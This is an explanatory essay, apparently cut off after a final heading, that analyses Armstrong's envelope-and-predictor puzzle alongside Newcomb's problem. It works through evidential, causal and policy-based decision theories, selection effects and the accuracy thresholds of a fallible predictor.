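# Should you refuse the £10? A Newcomb-like problem with an envelope and a predictor

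## The envelope, the £10 and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Writers in the field often argue with small invented cases, and the most useful are those in which two sensible-looking rules for choosing conflict. Stuart Armstrong posted one such case, *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha*, in March 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. He simplified it from a puzzle in Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010).

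In this problem, your friend Alpha sends you an envelope. As you are about to open it, Omega appears. Omega is a stock figure in such puzzles, a predictor who never lies and, in this story, is never wrong. He tells you that Alpha tossed a coin to decide whether to put £1,000,000 in the envelope or nothing. Omega knows the outcome, and he has also predicted what you will do. He offers you a £10 note and says he predicted that you would refuse it if and only if the envelope holds the £1,000,000. Do you take the £10 or refuse it?

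The coin is not essential. Armstrong also lets Alpha decide by whether a very distant digit of pi is odd or even. The digit is not random, but you cannot work it out on the spot, so for you a full envelope and an empty one start out equally likely, as with the coin.

Armstrong added a note after some of his first readers misunderstood the set-up. One reader thought "subcontracting" in the title meant that Omega ran everything, so that there might be no envelope without him. Armstrong explains in the note that Alpha sends the envelope regardless, and Omega chooses whether to turn up. You also keep the envelope whatever you say to Omega, who is not offering to buy it for £10. Four combinations are then conceivable.

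| | Envelope full | Envelope empty |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse the £10 | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| You take the £10 | £1,000,010 | £10 |

In either column, taking the £10 note leaves you £10 better off than refusing it. But if the announcement is true and Omega's prediction is correct, two of the four cells cannot occur. Nobody who hears the announcement takes the note and finds a million, or refuses it and finds nothing.

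A *taker* is an agent who would take the £10 on hearing the announcement, and a *refuser* is one who would turn it down. A *visit* is Omega's whole appearance, including the offer and the announcement.

### What the announcement means

There are two ways to bracket Omega's sentence. On the first, it compares two separate facts, what Omega predicted and what the envelope holds. It is true if he predicted that you would refuse the note and the envelope is full, or if he predicted that you would take the note and the envelope is empty. On the second, Omega made a conditional prediction, that you would refuse the note if the envelope was full and take it if the envelope was empty.

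It would be odd to be able to make that second forecast. You cannot see into the envelope, so your choice could follow its contents in both cases only if something linked your choice to Alpha's coin, and nothing in the story does. A commenter under *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* raised this difficulty.

Armstrong confirmed the first reading. His own wording has brackets round each half of the sentence, and his note explains that Omega is using XNOR, a logical operation that gives "true" when its two inputs match and "false" when they differ. He wrote "if and only if" because he thought readers would find it easier to follow. He also warned that Omega is not stating a mathematical theorem. A theorem lets you deduce one fact from another, such as that a whole number is divisible by 5 because it ends in 0. Omega is reporting only that two facts match, which can happen even when they are unrelated,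 so you can't deduce anything about the envelope from the prediction alone.

Another commenter offered a good comparison. In March 2010, the statement "You will take this $10 if and only if Barack Obama is president" was true of anyone who was about to take the money, even someone who would have taken it just as gladly if John McCain had been president.

Both readings leave the same two cells of the table open. Where they part is over the toss that did not happen. On Armstrong's reading, the announcement carries no information about what you would have done had the coin fallen the other way. (There is also a small gap in the wording, since "Omega did not predict a refusal" might mean that he made no prediction at all. The story closes it: Omega has predicted your actions, one way or the other.)

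### Newcomb's problem

The envelope problem resembles an older puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the usual version today, you face two boxes. One is open and contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast your choice. She put the million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. The contents of both boxes are now fixed.

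Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, but asked readers to suppose that her prediction is "almost certainly" right. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out that both of his boxes were closed, and that the open box and the percentages came later, to make the case easier to explain and to calculate with. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares use a predictor who has been right 99% of the time, which is the figure used here. The payoffs are as follows.

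| | Predictor expected one-boxing (closed box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (closed box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick was interested in a clash between two principles that had seemed compatible. The first, dominance, is to choose one act over another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in each column, so dominance favours it. The second is to maximize expected value, which means weighting each possible payoff by its probability and choosing the act with the highest total. If you use the probabilities conditional on each act, one-boxing has a much higher expected value, because 99 one-boxers in 100 find the million and 99 two-boxers in 100 find an empty box.

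In a version of Newcomb's problem with pounds and a smaller sure prize, the open box holds a £10 note, and the closed box holds £1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to leave the note and nothing if she expected you to take it. One-boxing then means refusing £10. The table for this version is identical to the one for Armstrong's envelope, and if the predictor never errs, the same two cells cannot occur. In both problems you can take a small sure sum, and the people who decline it are the ones whose envelope or closed box is full.

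Armstrong's readers also noticed the likeness. One asked whether the envelope problem was just a reformulation of Newcomb's problem, with Omega, Alpha and the coin together acting as the predictor, but later withdrew the suggestion. Another was confident that it was Newcomb's problem with a coin toss added, and so refused the £10. A third, who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, at first gave the opposite answer to the envelope problem but then began to change their mind.

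An answer to one problem doesn't simply carry over to the other, because the box and the envelope are filled differently. Newcomb's predictor uses her prediction to decide whether to fill the box. Alpha tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the envelope, and Omega's prediction affects only whether he can truthfully make his announcement. Whether this difference should change anyone's choice depends on what makes a choice good, and there are at least three views on that.

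### Three rules for choosing

Evidential decision theory (EDT) generalizes the argument for one-boxing. The rule is to choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Imagine learning that you have done a certain thing, revise your beliefs about the rest of the world in the light of it, and work out how well off you would then expect to be. Write *a* for the act, *x* for everything you have observed so far, *s* for a state the world may be in and *U* for the value of the result. The quantity to maximize is

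V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a, x) × U(a, s)

where P(s | a, x) is the probability of the state given both the act and the observations, and the sum runs over all the states. The formula gives no value for an act that you are already certain you will not perform, so an EDT agent must go into the decision with at least a little doubt about what she will do.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the EDT agent one-boxes, because one-boxing has a value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing has a value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She would one-box even if the predictor were barely better than chance, since the two values are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%. With £10 in the open box instead of $1,000, the break-even accuracy falls to 50.0005%.

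EDT's critics object that a conditional probability does not distinguish causes from symptoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of tossing a coin whose bias you do not know. If it lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss does not affect the second. The critics think a sensible agent wants to bring about good results, not merely to have evidence that they are coming.

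Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory built on that thought. Its rule is to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. There are several versions, and David Lewis's is among the neatest. Let *K* be a complete account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. You are unsure which such account is true, so you spread your probability over them and calculate

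EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K & a)

summing over every *K*. The probability of *K* has no condition on the act attached to it, and the whole disagreement with EDT comes from that omission.

Newcomb's problem has only two possibilities to consider, one in which the closed box is full whatever you do and one in which it is empty whatever you do. Let *p* be your probability that it is full. One-boxing then has an expected utility of $1,000,000 × *p*, and two-boxing has $1,000 more, regardless of *p*. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, and because a good predictor can foresee this, she usually finds the closed one empty.

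Some philosophers think that if the predictor is certain to be right, the choice in Newcomb's problem is just between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Howard Sobel in denying this, arguing that the one-boxer was sure to get her million but would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. Omega is infallible in the envelope problem too, so a causal theorist who accepts this reply cannot regard that infallibility by itself as a reason to refuse the £10.

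The third approach starts from something causal theorists admit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent who is offered the chance to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes the forecast. She would gladly accept, because committing then would help cause the million to be there. A causal theorist can therefore hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box when the time comes. Many people find that combination uncomfortable.

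Policy reasoning gets rid of it by having the agent act as she would have wanted to commit herself to act. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each thing you might observe, and Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that a decision theory should look for the best policy and then prescribe whatever act that policy assigns. Write π for a policy and *o* for an outcome. The quantity to maximize is

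EU(π) = Σₒ P₀(o if π) × U(o)

where P₀(o if π) is the probability, judged before you have observed anything, that an agent who follows π ends up with *o*. How to read the small word "if" in that expression is a matter of dispute, but for Newcomb's problem nothing turns on it: if you are the sort who one-boxes, the predictor very probably expected it.

The best-known theory of this kind is updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has its own source code and a string of data representing all its memories and sensations, and that has to pick an output. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent settles on a policy before updating on what she has seen. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) prefers this term to "policy selection",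 with good reason. An agent who compares policies using probabilities she has already updated on her observations will not get the effect she wants, so the subscript in P₀ is important, though easy to overlook.

In Newcomb's problem, you see the same $1,000 and the same closed box whether or not there is a million inside. There is only one thing to observe, so a policy is just a choice of one act. Under the formula, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the policy reasoner one-boxes. The EDT agent one-boxes on the same figures.

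EDT and policy reasoning agree in Newcomb's problem because you see the same scene whatever the closed box contains. In the envelope problem, what you see can vary, since Omega might not have come with his £10 and his announcement. An EDT agent includes the visit in *x* and then compares taking the £10 with refusing it. A policy reasoner uses her probabilities from before the visit, so she also counts the cases in which Omega stays away and she opens Alpha's envelope alone.

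## How the announcement can be true when the choice does not affect the envelope

Omega never lies, so he cannot make his announcement when it would be false. This section assumes that he then stays away, and a later section considers the possibility that he turns up and says something else. To know whether the announcement would be true, he has to know what the envelope holds and what you would do if he appeared, offered you the £10 and made the announcement. He can work out what you would do without appearing. His answer doesn't depend on Alpha's coin, because you would see the same sealed envelope and £10 note and hear the same words however the coin landed. You are therefore already a taker or a refuser before any visit, even if he never comes.

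### The four cases

An agent may be a taker or a refuser, and her envelope may be full or empty. In each of these four cases, we can check each half of Omega's sentence separately and see whether the two match.

| Agent | Envelope | "I predicted that you will refuse" | "There is £1,000,000 in the envelope" | Can Omega make the announcement? | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | Full | True | True | Yes | £1,000,000 |
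| Refuser | Empty | True | False | No | £0 |
| Taker | Full | False | True | No | £1,000,000 |
| Taker | Empty | False | False | Yes | £10 |

In the last row both halves of the sentence are false, so they match and Omega can speak.

A refuser can end up with nothing if Omega isn't there. This is easy to miss if you consider only the cases where Omega is there, because every refuser in those cases is rich.

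One commenter under *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* reached the same four cases by listing every combination of coin toss, prediction and action and crossing out the contradictory ones. Another commenter worried about the taker whose envelope is full. If she takes the £10 and then finds the million, it seems that Omega, who is never wrong, was wrong. But Omega does not make the announcement to her, so her finding the million does not contradict anything Omega said.

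A third commenter imagined giving envelopes to a thousand people, about half of whom would find money. The commenter found it inconceivable that exactly those people would also turn down a £10 note, while everyone with an empty envelope accepted one. That would be astonishing if Omega had to make his announcement to all thousand, but as someone replied, he could easily make the offer only to the people for whom his statement is true.

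### A thousand takers and a thousand refusers

Suppose Alpha sends envelopes to 1,000 takers and 1,000 refusers, tossing a coin for each, and the coin lands heads for half of each group. Omega visits everyone to whom he can truthfully make the announcement.

| | Envelope full | Envelope empty | Average among the visited | Average among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 takers | 500 get £1,000,000 each, with no visit | 500 get £10 each, with a visit | £10 | £500,005 |
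| 1,000 refusers | 500 get £1,000,000 each, with a visit | 500 get nothing, with no visit | £1,000,000 | £500,000 |

Among the people who meet Omega, the refusers receive a hundred thousand times as much as the takers. But if we count everyone, the takers are slightly ahead. They receive 500 × £1,000,000 + 500 × £10 = £500,005,000, against £500,000,000 for the refusers. Each group has 500 full envelopes, so the difference comes entirely from the takers' 500 ten-pound notes.

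Among the people Omega did not visit, the pattern is the reverse of the one among the visited, since all the takers have a million and all the refusers have nothing.

It doesn't matter much that Omega visits at every opportunity. If he visited only a random tenth of the people to whom he could speak truthfully, the visited takers would still average £10 and the visited refusers £1,000,000. Across the whole population, the takers' average lead would shrink from £5 to 50p.

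Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *Omega’s subcontracting to Alpha*, compared refusing the £10 to trying to become a lottery winner by selling existing winners the dietary supplement you take. If they buy it, a larger share of the supplement's users will be lottery winners, but nobody will have won anything as a result. Similarly, refusing the £10 moves Omega's visits from people with empty envelopes to people with full ones, and so raises the average winnings of those he visits.

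We can also use the example to work out what someone should believe about her envelope after hearing the announcement but before deciding whether to take the note. Omega visits 500 refusers, all with full envelopes, and 500 takers, all with empty ones. If she has no idea which kind of agent she is, the chance that her envelope is full is still one half. If the population were instead 1,600 refusers and 400 takers, Omega would visit 800 people with full envelopes and 200 with empty ones, so the chance would be 80%, the same as the proportion of refusers. In general, with an infallible Omega, her probability that the envelope is full should equal her probability that she will refuse. One of Armstrong's readers put the probability of a full envelope at zero for a determined taker, one for a determined refuser, and one half for someone who knows nothing about her own decision procedure.

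The announcement links her belief about the coin to her belief about what she will do. As she becomes surer of her choice, she becomes surer of what is in the envelope. But the announcement alone need not change her belief about the coin.

### The two causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from one thing to another if the first directly influences the second. Let "disposition" stand for whatever it is in the agent that leads to her choice and that a predictor can detect beforehand. Newcomb's problem then has this graph:

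disposition → prediction → contents of the closed box

disposition → choice

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a version of Newcomb's problem that shows where each causal arrow comes from. A participant spends a short while in an examination room, where the predictor may measure her height, weight and head size, or study her brain in more detail. After she leaves, the predictor forecasts her choice, and that forecast determines whether a million goes into the box. She then enters a second room, where she has a pencil and paper and ample time to think about her choice. Her thoughts there cannot affect the box, so no arrow runs from the choice to the contents. The two are still connected, because both depend on what she was like when she entered the examination room.

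That connection holds across everyone who plays, so we don't have to leave anybody out to find the correlation.

The envelope problem has a different graph:

disposition → prediction → visit ← contents of the envelope ← coin

disposition → choice

(Strictly, there should be an arrow from the visit to the choice too, because nobody can refuse a note without an offer. It makes no difference when we compare people who have all had a visit.)

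Nothing about the agent influences the envelope here. Her disposition affects Omega's prediction, and the coin determines the contents. The prediction and the coin are connected only through the visit, which is a common effect of both. Two unrelated causes can become correlated when we consider only cases in which a common effect has occurred. Statisticians call this restriction conditioning on a common effect, and the resulting correlation is a *selection effect*.

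For example, suppose a town starts with 400 restaurants. Half serve good food, half are on busy streets, and the two facts are unrelated, so there are 100 restaurants of each combination. The 100 with neither good food nor a busy street close, and the rest survive. Half of the 200 survivors on busy streets serve good food, while all 100 survivors on side streets do. A visitor who finds a restaurant open on a side street can therefore expect to eat well, although moving a restaurant to a side street would not improve its food. The correlation arises because food and location both affect survival, and the visitor sees only the survivors.

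Omega's visits are a stricter filter of the same kind. The closures remove one of the town's four combinations, which leaves a partial correlation among the remaining restaurants. Omega's honesty removes two of the four combinations in the envelope problem, so the correlation among the people who meet Omega is perfect.

The results for the visited people follow the same pattern as in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, so you could not tell from those people alone which of the two graphs had produced them. Wolpert and Benford (2009), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, use Bayes nets, which are graphs in which each variable has a probability conditional on its "parents", the variables with arrows leading straight into it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any combination of values. They note that more than one Bayes net can represent the same set of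 probabilities. You therefore cannot work out from a table of frequencies alone which way the influence runs, and you also need the story about Alpha and his coin.

Wolpert and Benford go on to a more ambitious claim, that Newcomb's problem is not a proper problem until somebody says which net it has. Write *g* for the prediction and *y* for the choice. They attribute to the one-boxer the breakdown

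P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

in which the predictor's accuracy fixes P(g | y). They attribute to the two-boxer the breakdown

P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g)

in which the choice and the prediction are independent. These cannot both be true if the predictor is any good, so on their view the two sides are answering different questions.

Neal objects that the second breakdown discards the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer can agree that the prediction and the choice are correlated and deny only that the choice affects the prediction. This seems right, and the envelope problem makes it easier to see. Disposition and contents are independent among all 2,000 agents but match perfectly among the 1,000 whom Omega visits, and nobody's choice influences an envelope in either group.

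### When Omega can make mistakes

So far Omega has been infallible. Let him now be fallible, though still honest, and let his accuracy depend on the kind of person he is dealing with. People who turn down free money might be easier to spot than people who accept it, or harder. Define

r_R = the chance that Omega predicts refusal, given that the agent is a refuser

r_T = the chance that Omega predicts taking, given that the agent is a taker.

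Omega's announcement is about what he predicted, so it can be true even if the prediction is wrong. If he wrongly predicted that a refuser would take the £10, and her envelope is empty, then both halves of the announcement are false and he can truthfully make it. She then refuses the £10 and finds nothing. A fallible Omega therefore allows the two combinations that an infallible one rules out.

We want the probability that the envelope is full, given the announcement and the agent's choice. Bayes' rule gives it. Start with a refuser. If her envelope is full, the announcement is true when Omega predicts refusal, which has probability r_R. If it is empty, the announcement is true when he predicts taking, which has probability 1 − r_R. The coin is fair and Omega visits whenever he can, so

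P(full | announcement, refusal) = (½ × r_R) / (½ × r_R + ½ × (1 − r_R)) = r_R

because the denominator comes to ½. For a taker with a full envelope, the announcement is true only if Omega mistakenly predicts refusal, with probability 1 − r_T. If her envelope is empty, it is true if he correctly predicts taking, with probability r_T. Hence

P(full | announcement, taking) = (½ × (1 − r_T)) / (½ × (1 − r_T) + ½ × r_T) = 1 − r_T

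With both accuracies at 1, these are 1 and 0, as in the table of four cases.

The derivation assumes that Omega's mistakes are independent of the coin, so he is no more likely to misjudge a refuser when her envelope is empty than when it is full. It also assumes that his accuracy applies to you personally. Neal builds a similar requirement into Newcomb's problem. Nothing you know about yourself, such as hating your decision theory course or feeling an initial pull towards one box, should change your estimate of the chance that the prediction is right, given what you choose.

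The earlier example had 1,000 refusers and 1,000 takers. With r_R = 0.9 and r_T = 0.6, Omega correctly predicts refusal for 450 of the 500 refusers with full envelopes and visits them. He also visits 50 of the 500 refusers with empty envelopes, because he wrongly predicts that they will take the note. So 450 of the 500 refusers he visits, or 90%, have £1,000,000 in the envelope. Among the 500 takers with full envelopes, he wrongly predicts refusal for 200 and visits them, and each goes home with £1,000,010. Among the 500 takers with empty envelopes, he correctly predicts taking for 300 and visits them. So 200 of the 500 takers he visits, or 40%, have £1,000,000 in the envelope.

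Among the people Omega visits, refusers now average £900,000 and takers £400,010. But Omega still visits half of each group, and every visited taker still accepts £10, so across the whole population takers still average £500,005 and refusers £500,000. Takers average £5 more than refusers however well Omega predicts.

These formulas assume a fair coin. Suppose instead that Alpha fills only one envelope in a hundred, and that Omega predicts refusal for 99% of refusers. Out of 10,000 refusers, 100 have full envelopes, and Omega visits 99 of them. The other 9,900 have empty envelopes, and Omega misjudges 99 of them and visits those too. A refuser who hears the announcement then has only an even chance of a million. An infallible Omega would never visit a refuser with an empty envelope, so any refuser he visited would find the million, whatever the coin's bias.

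Results like these have a standard format. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* explains that L. J. Savage's earlier framework attached probabilities only to the columns of a decision table, so each state had to have the same probability whichever act the agent chose. Richard Jeffrey added a second table, which gives the probability of each state given each act. For someone who has heard the announcement and knows that the coin was fair, the second table is:

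| | Envelope full | Envelope empty |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse the £10 | r_R | 1 − r_R |
| You take the £10 | 1 − r_T | r_T |

The gap between the two probabilities of a full envelope is r_R + r_T − 1. If Omega guesses by tossing a coin of his own, both accuracies are ½, the gap is zero, and your choice is no evidence about the envelope.

### What "90% accurate" means

Both r_R and r_T are probabilities of a prediction given the choice. Someone who says Omega is right about refusers 90% of the time might mean the reverse, that 90% of the people Omega expects to refuse do refuse. The two figures can differ greatly if takers and refusers are not equally common.

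Suppose that 20 out of 2,000 people are refusers, and that r_R and r_T are both 0.9. Omega correctly predicts refusal for 18 of the 20 refusers and wrongly predicts it for 198 of the 1,980 takers. Only 18 of the 216 people he expects to refuse will do so. So P(predicted refusal | refusal) is 90%, while P(refusal | predicted refusal) is about 8%.

The formulas above need the first of these. In this population, 10 refusers have full envelopes and 10 have empty ones. Omega visits 9 of the first group and 1 of the second, so a refuser who hears the announcement still has a 90% chance of a million, however rare refusers are. The 8% figure is the chance that a person refuses when Omega expects her to, so it doesn't tell you a refuser's chance of a million.

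Accuracy can also mean the proportion of all predictions that are correct, counting takers and refusers together. According to Neal, this is how the philosopher Isaac Levi understood the predictor's reliability in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975). Levi argued that Newcomb's problem then has no determinate solution, because EDT requires the probability that the predictor is right given each choice, and a high overall success rate does not determine those probabilities. Neal replies that it is natural to stipulate a high accuracy for each choice, since this measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people make each choice.

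Stipulating it removes the problem, but Levi's worry is a real one for anyone who hears only that Omega has a good record. Suppose that 1,980 of the 2,000 people are refusers, and that Omega predicts refusal for everyone. He is right 99% of the time. For him r_R is 1 and r_T is 0, and he can make his announcement only when the envelope is full. Everyone he visits therefore gets a million, and the takers keep the £10 as well.

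## The case for refusing: what the choice tells you about the envelope

Omega is standing in front of you and has made his announcement. EDT tells you to use everything you have observed, so an evidential decision theorist starts from there. The cases in which Omega stays away are no longer possibilities for her, and she leaves them out of the sum. In the cases that remain, every refuser has a full envelope and every taker has an empty one. With an infallible Omega, then,

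V(refuse) = 1 × £1,000,000 + 0 × £0 = £1,000,000

V(take) = 0 × £1,000,010 + 1 × £10 = £10

She can accept the whole story about Alpha's coin and still notice that, having heard the announcement, she will either refuse and open a full envelope or take the note and open an empty one. She does not have to believe that refusing puts money in the envelope. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), who are critics of EDT, state the thought behind it fairly in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*: to know how well off you would be after doing something, you should consider only the worlds in which you do it.

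The size of the offer hardly matters to the EDT agent, who would still refuse if Omega held out a cheque for £999,999 instead of £10.

### How accurate Omega has to be

For a fallible Omega, the previous section found that the probability of a full envelope, given the announcement, is r_R if you refuse and 1 − r_T if you take. The two values become

V(refuse) = r_R × £1,000,000

V(take) = (1 − r_T) × £1,000,000 + £10

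Refusing has the higher value when (r_R + r_T − 1) × £1,000,000 is more than £10, which means

r_R + r_T > 1.00001

If Omega is equally accurate with refusers and takers, refusing is worth more than taking as long as he is right more than 50.0005% of the time. Refusing can also be worth more when the two accuracies are very unequal. For example, if Omega recognises 99% of refusers and only 2% of takers, refusing is worth £990,000 and taking £980,010.

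The threshold is the same in Newcomb's problem with a £10 note in the open box. There the prediction decides the contents, so the closed box is full with probability r_R if you leave the note and 1 − r_T if you take it, and the values are those in the two lines above. In the envelope problem, the same probabilities follow from Bayes' rule and a fair coin. EDT's formula doesn't depend on how a probability came about, so an EDT agent who leaves the note in one problem must also leave it in the other.

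(The match is exact only for a fair coin. If Alpha fills one envelope in a hundred, an Omega who is equally good with both kinds of agent needs an accuracy of about 50.013%, which is still hardly better than guessing.)

### What the refusers said in 2010

One commenter under *Omega’s subcontracting to Alpha* argued for refusing as someone who had not thought the problem through before Omega appeared. They were not committed to taking or refusing the £10 and could do either, depending on which paid better. They saw that if they refused, the envelope had to contain £1,000,000, so they refused. They conceded that someone who had already worked out the best way to respond to such visits would be right to take the £10, but thought refusing was right for them because they had not.

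The refusers also accused the takers of "a higher-order version of the two-box mistake". Like a two-boxer, a taker says that the contents are already fixed and that the sure money is extra. But if Omega is infallible, takers find the envelope empty and miss out on the million every time Omega appears, including this time.

This is a serious charge against anyone who one-boxes because one-boxing is good evidence of a full box, since the evidence is just as good here. Anyone who one-boxes but takes the £10 needs some other reason for one-boxing.

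The takers answered that a choice cannot change how Alpha's coin landed. One of them also rejected the idea of an agent who is not yet a taker or a refuser. On this view, if you would knowingly refuse, you are already a refuser and Omega knows it, and your failure to notice has no "magical consequences". The same reply added that you can't treat both your choice and Omega's presence as given, because Omega visits only one kind of agent for each result of the coin.

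The point about undecided agents seems right, but it doesn't defeat the evidential argument. An EDT agent needs only to be unsure what she will do, and she can be unsure even if her disposition is already fixed. The other point is more fundamental, because it rules out holding the visit fixed and comparing the two choices, which is exactly what EDT does. Someone who refuses to reason that way has given up EDT, and the reply does not explain why an evidentialist should.

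Several commenters changed their minds. One had been misled by "the appearance of causation" from refusing the £10 to receiving the million, then saw that Alpha sends the million in the same fraction of possible worlds whatever Omega predicts. Another reconsidered after reading Nesov's analysis, and a third said they had changed their mind too. Someone who had made this mistake proposed calling it "Armstrong's trap". The trap catches people who know to one-box, and it is hard to spot because people who reason wrongly do receive more when Omega visits. At least some of these converts had been refusing because they thought it would somehow get them the money, which is a bad reason and one EDT never relied on.

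Another argument for refusing rests on caution and needs no view about evidence and causes. One commenter had misunderstood the problem in at least three ways, was now about 95% confident of having it right, and doubted that even direct confirmation would raise this above 99.9%. Refusing the £10 is the better bet if there is more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance that you have misread the story and that refusing really does secure the million. Armstrong replied that Omega, in deference to such doubts, would take back the £10 and return with a cheque for £100,000. The commenter said they would take it, which is the right choice given their doubt of only 5%, because the break-even chance is now about 10%. The argument gives a confused person a good reason to refuse £10, but not someone who is sure how the story works.

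### Managing the news

Causal theorists have long called choices like refusing the £10 "managing the news". In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis complained that the noncausal theory recommends this "irrational policy" about things you have no control over. He compared it to an ostrich's policy of declining something good even though doing so does nothing to prevent something bad. In the envelope problem, the good thing is the £10 and the bad thing is an empty envelope.

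In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow distinguishes news that you are in a good world from news that your act can make the world better. He holds that the first kind does not count in favour of the act. Refusing the £10 brings only the first kind. It tells you that the envelope is full, but you are still £10 worse off than if you had taken the money.

EDT has a defence against the ostrich comparison. Isaacs and Levinstein report that the philosopher Arif Ahmed would reserve the label for a theory that recommends interfering directly with your own beliefs, for example by swallowing a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. The refuser isn't deceiving herself either, because she believes her envelope is full and finds the million when she opens it.

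Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis was right about EDT but picked a poor case to prove it. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and some theories recommend one-boxing for reasons other than the good news it would bring. FDT recommends it because it treats the prediction as depending on the output of your decision procedure. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory recommends following the plan you would have committed to at the start of your life, and that plan would have included one-boxing. To argue against EDT, Isaacs and Levinstein therefore want a case in which it gives clearly bad advice and the other theories do not.

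In the case they offer, a fiendish organisation abducts John and tosses a fair coin in private. His captors will free him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. While he waits in a cell, he goes through two rounds, and in each round a light flashes. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with 90% probability and green with 10%. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed. If John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round will show red too. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he is now looking at a red light.

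If John is someone who doesn't pay, the light hasn't been rigged, and his chance of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light himself, so the light is weaker evidence of tails. His chance of torture is then between 50% and 90%. Isaacs and Levinstein get a single figure, about 86.7%, by making one of the two lights bright and the other dim, in random order. This avoids a dispute about how to reason when two moments feel exactly alike. John cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so according to EDT he should pay.

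Paying makes red lights more common, and so makes each one less alarming, but it doesn't affect the coin. Refusing the £10 similarly changes what a visit from Omega indicates. A visit is good news for a refuser and bad news for a taker, but refusers have no more full envelopes than takers do. The envelope problem also isolates EDT in the way Isaacs and Levinstein want, since CDT and FDT both take the £10. They say much the same about XOR Blackmail, a similar problem in which a predictor demands money by letter. They think it supports the ostrich charge, but less strongly than John's case, which has no exotic predictor and in which the agent tampers with the signal directly.

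None of this forces a committed evidentialist to change their mind. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that any sensible theory does best by its own standard, and that a critic can at most make that standard look foolish. The envelope problem does this less well than John's case, because the refuser ends up with a million, while John has paid a dollar and still very probably faces torture.

A small change to the story makes refusing look worse. Suppose that Omega is 99% accurate with both kinds of agent, that he lets you look inside the envelope before you answer, and that his forecast took account of whether you would look. Once you know what is inside, taking the note just gets you another £10, so even EDT tells you to take it. An EDT agent can foresee that she will take the £10 if she looks, with an expected total of £10,010, and refuse it if she doesn't, with an expected £990,000. She would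 therefore pay up to £979,990 not to look. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a version of Newcomb's problem like this and find it less damaging than John's case, because the agent pays to prevent a later choice that she already regards as a mistake. The EDT agent with the envelope can say the same, but she would still be willing to pay nearly a million pounds to avoid seeing the result of a coin toss.

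### Does knowing yourself remove the correlation?

Some defenders of EDT deny that it gives the embarrassing advice. *Egan and Agents* discusses an example from Huw Price in which a pre-migrainous state causes people to eat chocolate and later causes a migraine, but eating chocolate does not itself cause migraines. EDT appears to imply that Coco, who loves chocolate, should abstain, since eating it would be a bad sign. Ellery Eells's *tickle defence* is that Coco can feel the craving, or "tickle", before he decides. Once he has noticed it, he already has the bad news, and he learns nothing more from whether he eats the chocolate.

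Suppose you examine yourself in front of Omega and become 99.9% sure that you will take the £10. You should then be 99.9% sure that the envelope is empty. But it is still true that if you refuse, the envelope is full, because Omega's honesty guarantees that his prediction matches the contents and his infallibility guarantees that it matches what you do. EDT therefore still values refusing at £1,000,000 and taking at £10, so it recommends refusing, against your inclination. The values are the same if you are 99.9% sure that you will refuse. Self-knowledge changes how likely you think a full envelope is, but it doesn't change the two conditional probabilities that EDT uses. Coco's correlation came from a craving that he could notice, whereas this one comes from Omega's visit and remains whatever you learn about yourself.

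Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about XOR Blackmail, where an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays. The only exception they find is an agent who is completely certain that she won't pay, because the value EDT assigns to paying is then undefined. They think poorly of a theory that gets the right answer only after someone else has worked it out and convinced the agent that she will follow it.

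Price has a related defence. Most people who avoid chocolate don't crave it. If Coco avoids it only to escape bad news, he is an unusual abstainer, and the statistics for abstainers in general may not apply to him. This doesn't help with the envelope either. Few people refuse £10 because they don't want money, so the usual motive for refusing is wanting the good news, and Omega predicts people with that motive as well as he predicts anyone. *Egan and Agents* makes a similar observation about one-boxers.

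### Deciding to refuse and refusing

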